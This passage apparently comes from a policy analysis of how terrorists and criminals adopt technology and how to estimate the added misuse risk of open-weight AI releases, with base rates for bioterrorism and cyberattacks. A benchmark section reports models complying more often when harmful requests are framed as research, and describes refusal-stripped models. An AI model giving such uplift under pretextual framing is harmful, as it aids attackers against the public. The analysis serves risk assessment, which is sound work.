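However, Horowitz measured every group's age as of 2006, regardless of when it adopted the tactic. Hezbollah carried out its first suicide attack in 1982, the year he gives for its founding, but his data treat it as 24 years old. His results therefore compare groups founded early with groups founded late, which had more examples to copy. They don't show that a group becomes less flexible as it ages, although he interprets them that way. For instance, he estimates that a religious group's chance of adoption falls from 50–60 per cent in its first five years to 27 per cent by its fifteenth.

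Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, corrected problems in Horowitz's research design and found that the spread of suicide attacks did not support his theory. Groups that fought states with powerful conventional forces were more likely to use suicide attacks, which suggests that they adopted the tactic because they needed it. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Gilli and Gilli also argue that a group's size is a better measure of its flexibility than its age. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* offers another explanation, that collectivist cultures make attackers easier to recruit.

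Adopting a chatbot requires much less organisational change than starting a suicide campaign, because one member can use it to translate leaflets without asking anyone. Horowitz notes that experienced groups often do well with small improvements to existing methods, so his theory is consistent with even old groups adopting AI quickly for such work. It predicts more resistance if a model threatens the standing of a group's planners or weapons experts.

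### Cheap and accessible technologies

Audrey Kurth Cronin's book *Power to the People* (2020) puts more weight on the technology itself. She separates closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, which states control, from open ones, such as dynamite, which spread widely outside the state (Law, Avant and colleagues, *Roundtable XII-14*, 2021). According to a review from Air University Press, she thinks a technology spreads to violent groups when it is accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and no longer cutting-edge.

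Cronin's main historical cases are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. War on the Rocks reports her finding that, of 1,291 recorded bombings, the vast majority happened within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This fits her theory, but the factories may have been near cities, which had more targets and more newspapers to report an explosion. Both of her cases are also technologies that spread, so they don't show how many cheap and simple ones violent groups ignored. A reviewer for the American Physical Society objects that she does not make a strong case that terrorists can launch the attacks she expects from newer technologies.

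Small open-weight models meet most of her criteria, but the largest are less suitable because they are harder to run. Her theory also suggests that groups will often use models that are a year or two old.

Fishman (2026) argues in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* that such models may be good enough, because many terrorists accept inaccuracy that an army would not. Fishman used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now co-owns a company that sells safety services to AI developers, an interest he declares.

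A few groups, including Aum Shinrikyo, have pursued chemical or biological weapons even though these are neither cheap nor simple. *Modelling Terrorist Technology Transfer*, by Earnhardt and the unconventional weapons specialist Gary Ackerman, uses general research on technology transfer to build a first model of how technology reaches such groups, and applies it to one emerging threat. If the transfer of knowledge is the main obstacle, an AI model would help most when a group already wants such a weapon but cannot find anybody to teach its members how to make one.

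The table applies each account to open-weight models. The last column is an inference, since most of this research is older than the models.

| Account | What mainly decides adoption | Likely early users of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and RAND colleagues | The group's ability to learn | Groups with stable membership, expert contacts and time to experiment |
| Dolnik | Examples to copy | Groups in touch with a successful user |
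| Horowitz | The organisational change required | New groups, and older ones if the tool fits their routines |
| Gilli and Gilli | Tactical need | Groups whose usual methods fail against a strong state |
| Cronin | Cost and ease of use | Individuals and small groups |
| Earnhardt and Ackerman | Whether knowledge reaches the group | Groups that want an unconventional weapon but lack a teacher |

These accounts can lead to different predictions about the same group. An old organisation that is losing to a powerful army strongly needs new methods but also has established routines, so Gilli and Gilli would expect it to adopt those methods sooner than Horowitz would.

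### Criminals can rent skill

A terrorist group usually has to learn a method itself or find an ally to teach it, but criminals can often buy what they need. In ransomware, some people write the software, others sell stolen logins, and an "affiliate" carries out the attack. In 2024 American prosecutors said that the developer of LockBit, a ransomware service, took 20 per cent of each ransom and left the rest to the affiliate. An attacker with little money could therefore use a skilled programmer's software and pay most of what it cost only after receiving the ransom.

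Grading each person separately will underrate such an attack. The affiliate might belong at OC1 or OC2 by budget and skill, but a much more capable team wrote the software. RAND's levels apply to operations, so an analyst can include what the affiliate has rented. It would still be wrong to grade him as if the whole team worked for him, because he can repeat the kinds of attack that the software supports but can't make its developers spend six months breaking into one well-defended bank.

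These markets can reduce the marginal risk of a release, because a criminal who already rents good tools may gain nothing but savings by switching to a model. But they can also spread a model's benefits among criminals much faster. Suppose each of 50 criminal groups has an independent 10 per cent chance of learning to use a new model well this year. On average, five will succeed. But if any successful group would sell its results to the others, there is a 99.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) that all 50 could get them.

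There is little sign of such a change across the criminal market. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) concludes that criminals' use of generative AI has not yet significantly disrupted the cybercrime economy. Single operators have run large campaigns with AI, which is compatible with this conclusion if such operators are still rare.

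Terrorists could in principle rent hackers too. Yet Glazzard and colleagues know of no destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation, even though President Obama warned of such attacks in 2009. Criminals have sold hacking tools and services for much of the period since then, so a lack of access probably doesn't fully explain the absence of attacks. Sellers may refuse customers who would attract the attention of intelligence agencies, and terrorists may prefer bombs, knives and vehicles.

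### A test of what models will answer

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works to counter terrorists' use of the internet, published a pilot benchmark of how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Its researchers listed 152 kinds of misuse and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. They asked each question once, in text, with no follow-up. The purpose stated in the question was openly harmful, neutral or supposedly for research. To measure uplift, the researchers compared the answers with what an automated web search could gather from public sources.

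Almost a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave meaningful uplift. The models refused 57 per cent of requests outright and answered another 15 per cent after giving a warning. When the researchers changed only the stated purpose, from causing harm to doing research, the share of requests the models complied with rose from 17 to 42 per cent.

Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Two of the open models, which third parties had altered to remove refusals, complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

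The pilot is too small to rank the models precisely. It produced about 92 responses per model, little more than one for each combination of misuse and stated purpose. The two altered versions made up about 7 per cent of the models tested, so they may have raised the average by several percentage points. But the results may understate what a persistent user could get by rewording a question or asking for more detail.

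The benchmark measures what models will provide, not what terrorists do with them. The researchers wrote all the requests, and nobody tried to carry out an attack with the answers. Suppose 1,000 people are planning attacks, 10 per cent of them ask a model for help, a third of those who ask get a useful answer, and 10 per cent of those who get one can act on it. The model then helps about three people. It would help ten if everyone who asked got a useful answer, or if the models stayed the same but 30 per cent of the planners asked. Adoption, which the benchmark does not measure, can therefore matter as much as safeguards.

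### What terrorists have done with AI

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of real cases. By July 2026 it included more than 30 plots and attacks in which someone had used AI for operational help. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. AI did not necessarily cause those deaths, since some of the attackers might have succeeded without it. The list probably also misses recent cases, because arrests and trials can come months or years after the event.

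Two American cases from 2025 show how hard it is to judge what AI contributed. Las Vegas police said a soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosives before a vehicle blew up outside a hotel in January. The soldier served in the special forces and probably had other ways to find the information. Prosecutors said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May had also researched explosives with an AI chat program. Both men died, and neither killed anyone else.

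Other attackers have used AI as a companion or relied on ordinary consumer technology. Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation has highlighted the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a chatbot he treated as his girlfriend before police arrested him at Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021. According to Broekaert and Clarke, the man who drove into a crowd in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 had rented an electric truck through a peer-to-peer service, perhaps because it was quiet.

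There is less evidence that organisations plan attacks with AI. Glazzard and colleagues report that terrorists use language models to produce, translate and transcribe propaganda, and that a magazine of the Islamic State's Khorasan branch has encouraged supporters to use AI. But they cite a 2024 study that found such efforts "predominantly low-stakes, low-impact". They also cite an unpublished 2026 paper by Thomas Hegghammer, a scholar of jihadism, who thinks jihadis are not currently using generative AI because they have no operational need for it. Groups may also avoid AI because they fear surveillance, or worry that machine-written religious propaganda will weaken their authority among their followers.

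In its 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Washington research institute CSIS expects AI to strengthen existing trends, such as attacks by lone actors and online propaganda, more than to create new forms of terrorism. In *Network Technologies for Networked Terrorists*, Don, Frelinger and colleagues (2007) similarly expected communications technology to modestly improve terrorists' supporting activities but not to dramatically improve their attacks.

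These findings are reassuring about terrorist organisations up to 2026 but less so about individuals, because the people in the documented attacks did not need a leader's approval to use a chatbot.

### How long the delay might be

Terrorist groups have varied widely in how long they take to adopt new methods. Fatah took almost two decades to adopt suicide bombing. Fishman recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda made so little use of social media, and that three years later the group was adopting it in earnest. Adopting chatbots is more like adopting social media, because a group has to change little to use them. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a three-year delay would have ended in late 2025. If groups still make little use of AI for attacks, they may be slower this time or may not have found it very useful.

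Easier tools speed up adoption only if difficulty was causing the delay. A model that runs on an ordinary laptop would help a group that cannot manage a server, and a private copy of the model would reduce the fear of surveillance. Neither would persuade leaders who see no need for AI or who distrust it. Poor internet access can also slow adoption. Glazzard and colleagues note that only 13 per cent of people in Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, were online in 2025.

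These delays apply to a group's first use of a technology, not to every new version. Suppose a developer withholds an open model for six months in 2026. A group that first adopts AI in 2029 will use the best open model available then, so the six months make no difference to it. A criminal who already uses open models could switch to the new one on the day of its release, so withholding it delays him by the full six months. A developer that relies on terrorists' slow adoption to make a release safe should therefore consider existing AI users separately, who probably include many more criminals than terrorists.

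## Counting the actors in each tier and their attempts

An estimate of the harm from a release needs a count of attempts as well as a grade for each attacker. Risk analysts multiply four numbers for each tier and add up the results:

Risk per year = sum over all tiers of (number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success)

The second number is the attempt rate. The first three together give the expected number of successful attacks a year, and the fourth converts that into deaths or dollars. To find the harm a release adds, an analyst does this calculation with and without the release and takes the difference.

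### Which numbers a release changes

A release most directly raises the chance that an attack succeeds, because the model helps with part of it. It may also raise the attempt rate, if attacks look easier or one hacker can use AI to run several at once. Kempkey and colleagues consider an increase in harm per successful attack only a "realistic possibility", since AI can improve a plan without removing the physical obstacles to carrying it out.

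Whether a release changes the number of actors depends on whom the analyst counts. It may add nobody to a count of people who want to attack, but it adds people to a count of those who also have a realistic chance of success. Either count can work, but an analyst who adds the newly capable people and also raises the whole tier's success rate because of them has counted the model's help twice.

All the numbers in the next table are invented.

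| Tier | Actors | Attempts per actor per year | Success before release | Success after release | Extra successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actors | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| Groups | 20 | 0.05 | 2% | 4% | 0.02 |
| States | 10 | 0.001 | 50% | 52% | 0.0002 |

Lone actors together make ten attempts a year, and the release raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, which gives 0.02 extra successes a year, or one every 50 years. Groups make only one attempt a year, but the release raises their chance of success by 2 percentage points, so they add the same number of successes. States add one success every 5,000 years. If a state's attack does 100 times as much harm as one by a lone actor or group, all three tiers add equally to the risk.

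If a state's success counts as 100 ordinary ones, states accounted for 0.5 of the total risk of 0.53 before the release, or 94 per cent. A planner who ranked the tiers by existing risk would therefore concentrate on states and neglect the other two tiers, which account for two-thirds of the increase in risk from the release.

The result is very sensitive to the attempt rates. If each lone actor makes 0.1 attempts a year instead of 0.01, lone actors add 0.2 successes and account for five-sixths of the added risk. If each makes 0.001, they account for about 5 per cent. A tenfold error in one tier's attempt rate can therefore move that tier from tied for the largest share of the added risk to clearly the largest or smallest, and for most kinds of serious attack nobody knows the rate to within a factor of ten.

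When a release changes both the number of attempts and their chance of success, the two effects also multiply. If the release doubled lone actors' attempts and tripled their chance of success, it would add 0.05 successes a year. An analyst who calculated the two effects separately and added them would get only 0.03.

### What the incident records contain

The largest public record of attacks is the Global Terrorism Database. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, built it from several earlier collections. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* reports that the database lists more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019, and that only 38 of them involved biological weapons. That is 0.02 per cent of the total and less than one a year.

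The database leaves out plots that never reached an attempt. It also lacks most of 1993, one of the years in which Aum Shinrikyo released bacteria in Tokyo, because the original records were lost. START's separate database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, known as POICN, covers plots and efforts to acquire a weapon as well as attacks. This makes it a better source for attempt rates, though it can include only plots that were discovered and made public.

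Other counts of biological attacks give similar totals. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, use a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 and 24 biocrimes from 1990 to 2015. A biocrime is an attack with a personal or criminal motive, such as poisoning a relative. Each kind happened about once a year, and other estimates they reviewed range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year.

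Many of these incidents were hoaxes or threats. Bleek's stricter count, which includes only efforts to make airborne weapons, is two. The attempt rate can therefore be one a year or one every few decades, depending on what counts as an attempt. The stricter definition is usually the right one for a release decision, because a model's technical help makes no difference to someone who mails flour as a hoax.

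The success rate is no easier to estimate. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone. That is a rate of 2.4 per cent, but one success in 42 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.06 to 12.6 per cent. The rate for serious attempts is probably higher than 2.4 per cent, because the 42 include hoaxes, which could not have succeeded.

### Attempts that nobody recorded

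The missing attempts include some that governments hide, as well as foiled and abandoned plots. An international treaty bans biological weapons, so a state that develops or uses them has a strong reason to hide it, and an outbreak it causes may look natural.

Leaving failed attempts out of the data distorts some calculations but not others. Suppose a database lists ten attempts a year, one of them successful, but omits another 90 that failed. An analyst using it will put the success rate at 10 per cent when it is 1 per cent. If a trial then finds that a model doubles the chance of success, the analyst will correctly predict one more success a year, because the low count of attempts offsets the high success rate. But if the trial finds a gain of 2 percentage points, the analyst will predict 0.2 more successes a year when the true figure is 2.

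Analysts who work from incident records should therefore ask whether an uplift result is more likely to apply to real attackers as a ratio or as a percentage-point difference. Neither form is reliable when the records omit successes as well as failures, as they may for secret attacks by states.

Historians have at least counted state biological weapons programmes. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks* cites the biological weapons expert Seth Carus, who found that no more than eight ran at the same time between 1915 and 2015. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of use or possible use by states from 1915 to 2000. The programmes they list lasted about 277 years in total, or about one such case for every 15 years that a state had a programme.

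That is about 65 times the rate in the invented example. But most of the cases date from before the treaty, and many from the world wars. Millett and Snyder-Beattie allow for this by halving their estimate of the annual chance of biological warfare somewhere in the world, from about 20 to about 10 per cent. An analyst who thinks the treaty changed states' behaviour would cut the estimate much further.

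Estimates of how many people have the skills for an attack are also rough. The Stanford thesis *Guns, Germs, And Alleles* (Frankel, 2020) used scientific publications to estimate how many people could make viruses artificially, and argued that the pool was small but growing as the techniques spread. Publications leave out technicians and people who work in secret, and they include co-authors who did none of the experimental work.

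### What a record of no events implies

Many kinds of attack that worry planners have never happened. If such attacks occur independently at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in 30 years is e^(−30r), which is about 5 per cent when r is 0.1. Thirty years without an attack are therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as one every ten years.

The upper limit on attacks per year is roughly three divided by the number of years without an attack. Lowering that limit to one attack a century would take 300 such years, and by then the technology would have changed so much that the early years would be irrelevant.

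If analysts know how many attempts there were, the same method gives an upper limit on the chance of success. Three hundred serious attempts without a success imply a success rate of no more than about 1 per cent. If there were only three attempts and all of them also failed, the success rate could be over 60 per cent.

A few years without a success after a release are even weaker evidence. In the invented example, lone actors and groups together average 0.03 successes a year before the release and 0.07 after it. The chance of three years without a success is 91 per cent at the old rate and 81 per cent at the new one. Three such years are likely even though the risk has more than doubled, so a developer that cites them as proof that its release was harmless has hardly any evidence.

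A record of few successful attacks may also reflect either few attempts or a low chance of success per attempt. Suppose one kind of attack succeeds once a century on average. Attackers may make 0.1 attempts a year with a 10 per cent chance of success, or ten attempts a year with a 0.1 per cent chance. If a release raised the chance of success to 20 per cent in both cases, attackers in the first case would succeed about once every 50 years, and those in the second about twice a year.

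*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is closer to the second explanation. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was too difficult, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. On this view, past attempt rates are a poor guide to future ones, because people who expect to fail do not try. The opposing view is that hardly anyone wants to use such weapons, and jihadist planners' lack of interest in AI gives it some support. Much of the disagreement about open release is about which view is right, which a list of past attacks cannot settle.

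### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Another approach is to ask who would be responsible if a biological attack happened. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple mathematical model in which actors' power follows a power law, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones. The chance of success at each step of the risk chain follows an S-shaped curve, which is near zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for strong ones.

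The calculations in *Who Should We Fear More* suggest that the perpetrator would probably be a strong actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, ten strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance, and every actor tries once.

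| Steps in the chain | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.001 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

When an attack takes seven steps, strong actors account for nearly every success, but when it takes three, weak actors account for more successes than strong ones. A model that made four of the seven steps almost certain to succeed for anyone who used it would have the same effect as removing those steps, helping weak actors enormously and strong actors only a little.

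Current language models probably do much less than that. Sandberg and Nelson also found that the hardest step is the main limit when the steps differ in difficulty. If weak actors had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing one of the three remaining steps, their expected successes would fall from ten back to 0.001.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the worst kind of attack, one that uses a new disease able to spread across the world, would require a long and expensive testing programme, because nobody can calculate from a disease's design how it will spread among real people. He thinks this testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, and that AI would not make it easier. He concludes that only attackers with large resources could succeed, and that governments should rely on intelligence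 agencies to find their programmes instead of restricting what large numbers of people can use.

If he is right, amateurs who download a model add little to the risk of a global catastrophe. But he argues from general principles and has no measurements of how hard the step is. His argument also does not cover known diseases or attacks that harm hundreds of people, because an attacker could skip the testing for those.

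Sandberg and Nelson's result is about who is likely to carry out an attack, not the effect of a release. In the invented example at the start of this section, groups were the most likely source of a successful attack before the release, but lone actors gained as much from the release as groups did.

### Estimates with little or no record to draw on

Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to compare ordinary biological attacks with ones that could end humanity. For the ordinary ones they used the historical record, and their round figures give these expected deaths:

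| Category | Expected number per century | Deaths in each | Expected deaths per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and terrorism | 100 | 1 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Smaller acts of biological warfare | 10 | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Larger acts of biological warfare | 1 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Criminals and terrorists account for 100 of the 111 attacks but only about 1 per cent of the deaths. Which end of the scale an analyst would worry about therefore depends on whether they count attacks or deaths.

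There is no record of attacks that ended humanity, so the likelihood of one was estimated by three different methods. The first was an informal survey at a conference in 2008, where the median participant put the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100 at 2 per cent, or roughly 0.02 per cent a year.

For their second method, Millett and Snyder-Beattie began with an existing estimate that accidents in American research on dangerous viruses had a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. The resulting risk of extinction is between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million a year.

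The third extends the statistical pattern of past attacks. Researchers had found that a terrorist attack with chemical or biological weapons becomes about a third as likely with each tenfold rise in the death toll. Extending that pattern to five billion deaths, and assuming one attack a year and a 10 per cent chance that that many deaths would lead to extinction, gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year. A similar calculation for war gives 5 in 10 million.

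The highest of these estimates is more than 10,000 times the lowest. The third, the terrorism estimate, is also fragile because it extrapolates from attacks that killed at most thousands of people to one that kills most of the world's population. The rule that each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack about three times less likely corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. An exponent of 0.6 would cut this estimate to about a ninth of its value.

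That method also doesn't distinguish between attacker tiers. It treats every terrorist attack as a draw from the same distribution, so it gives a lone poisoner the same tiny chance of killing billions as a large organisation with its own laboratories. It therefore can't show how a release would affect one tier and not another.

### Recent models of AI misuse

Since 2025 several researchers have applied the formula to AI. Murray and colleagues (2025) set out a six-step method: describe scenarios, build a risk model, estimate the risk without AI, choose tests that indicate the AI model's ability, estimate the uplift, and combine the results. They use estimates from experts and simulated experts, and repeated random draws to show how uncertain the total is.

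Anterola and colleagues follow this method for cyberattacks, with five attacker tiers adapted from RAND's, ranging from AT1 (low-skilled attackers who make many attempts) to AT5 (states). They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower limit.

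They then assume that AI raises the number of attacks and, for the three lowest tiers, the chance that an attack succeeds. They assume the harm from each successful attack stays the same. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, available to the public through an API, they calculate $67.9 billion of extra harm a year. About 73 per cent of that comes from the two lowest tiers' use of fraudulent emails and common malware.

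That is not strong evidence that a release matters most in the hands of unskilled criminals, because Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each kind of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they describe the dominance of the lowest tiers as a modelling choice. They also leave out what defenders gain from AI, although spam filters and similar tools are most developed against the attacks in these tiers. If defenders' AI prevented three-quarters of the extra harm from the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

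To compare ways of releasing a model, the researchers multiply the extra harm by a number that is 1 for public access through an interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. With a multiplier of 1.5 for open weights, publishing the weights of a model already publicly available through an interface would add about $34 billion a year in harm. The simplest version uses one multiplier for all attackers, so it assumes that publishing the weights helps email fraudsters and elite hackers in the same proportion. A fuller version allows the multiplier to vary by kind of attack. In both versions, the multipliers are the researchers' own guesses.

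The uplift figures have weak support too. Anterola and colleagues take some of their probabilities from Barrett and colleagues (2025), who modelled AI's effect on nine kinds of cyberattack and labelled them with RAND's levels. A panel of human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine, a ransomware attack by an OC3 group on a small or medium-sized company.

Anterola and colleagues decline to give a total for biology. Cyber analysts can check their estimates against breach reports and lists of known flaws, but in biology nobody has observed the attempt rate, the success rate or the harm of the kind of attack the developers' policies describe. Anterola and colleagues call the rate of successful sophisticated attacks effectively zero. That fairly describes the record, though 30 years without one would also be compatible with a rate of one such attack a decade.

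Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, estimate total expected casualties from chemical and biological weapons. They asked a small open model with weakened safeguards for instructions, estimated the chance that someone following them would succeed, and multiplied it by the average casualties in past attacks. For nerve gas, a 0.82 per cent chance of success and an average of about 2,315 casualties give 19 expected casualties per attempt. They multiply this by 30 attempts a year to get 568 expected casualties a year.

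The figure of 30 is their count of mass murders in the United States in 2017, so the calculation assumes that as many people would attempt a nerve gas attack as commit mass murder by any means. At one attempt a decade, the total would be about 2 casualties a year. The harm figure is also doubtful. It comes from five events that killed more than 1,875 people, and Aum Shinrikyo's two main attacks account for fewer than 30 of those deaths. Governments probably caused most of the rest, so the calculation assumes that a novice with a chatbot could kill as many people as an army could.

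Kim and Potluri describe their scores as order-of-magnitude estimates, but the scores may be less accurate than that. For anthrax, they calculated a success rate of 1.2 per cent, while two experts with doctorates who read the same instructions estimated 16.5 per cent.

### Attackers who adapt

In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed a Department of Homeland Security assessment that compared the risk of terrorists using each of 28 pathogens. The committee objected that the assessment treated terrorists' choices as random events with fixed probabilities. Unlike a storm, an attacker may respond to a new defence by choosing another target.

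*The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, a chapter of the committee's National Academies report, points out that analysts can estimate the probability of losses of different sizes much more easily for natural disasters than for bioterrorism. It also lists terrorists among the parties with an interest in the assessment, since they would want to learn what the government believes and plans.

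The formula can underestimate the effect of a release when attackers adapt to it. Suppose groups make ten attempts a year, split equally between two methods, each with a 2 per cent chance of success. They succeed 0.2 times a year on average. A release then raises the chance for the first method to 10 per cent. If the groups keep splitting their attempts equally, they succeed 0.6 times a year, an increase of 0.4. If they all switch to the first method, they succeed once a year, an increase of 0.8.

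Defenders adapt too. If they reduce the first method's chance of success to 4 per cent, the groups that switched succeed 0.4 times a year. An analyst who uses fixed attempt rates will miss both reactions, which may not cancel out. One remedy is to recalculate the risk assuming that each tier chooses the attack that suits it best, which gives a more pessimistic estimate than fixed rates do.

Defenders of rough estimates accept most of this criticism. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their figures are useful for comparing risks of very different sizes but are not precise measurements. Some conclusions also hold across a wide range of assumptions. Anterola and colleagues find that public access to a highly capable model adds more than $1 billion of harm a year whether cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion, although this result still depends on their assumptions about uplift.

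Writing the numbers down also helps people see what they disagree about. Suppose two members of a company's board disagree about a release. When they fill in the formula, they find they agree about the number of groups, the uplift and the harm, but one expects an attempt every year and the other every century. Another uplift trial would not narrow their disagreement, because it cannot measure how often anyone tries.

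They can then work out how much the disagreement matters. If the release raises a group's chance of success by 2 percentage points and a success costs $1 billion, each attempt adds $20 million of expected harm. If the release brings $20 million of benefits a year, it does more good than harm only if groups make fewer than one attempt a year. The board therefore needs only good reason to believe that the rate is above or below one attempt a year. Police and intelligence agencies are more likely to know that than the people who test the model.
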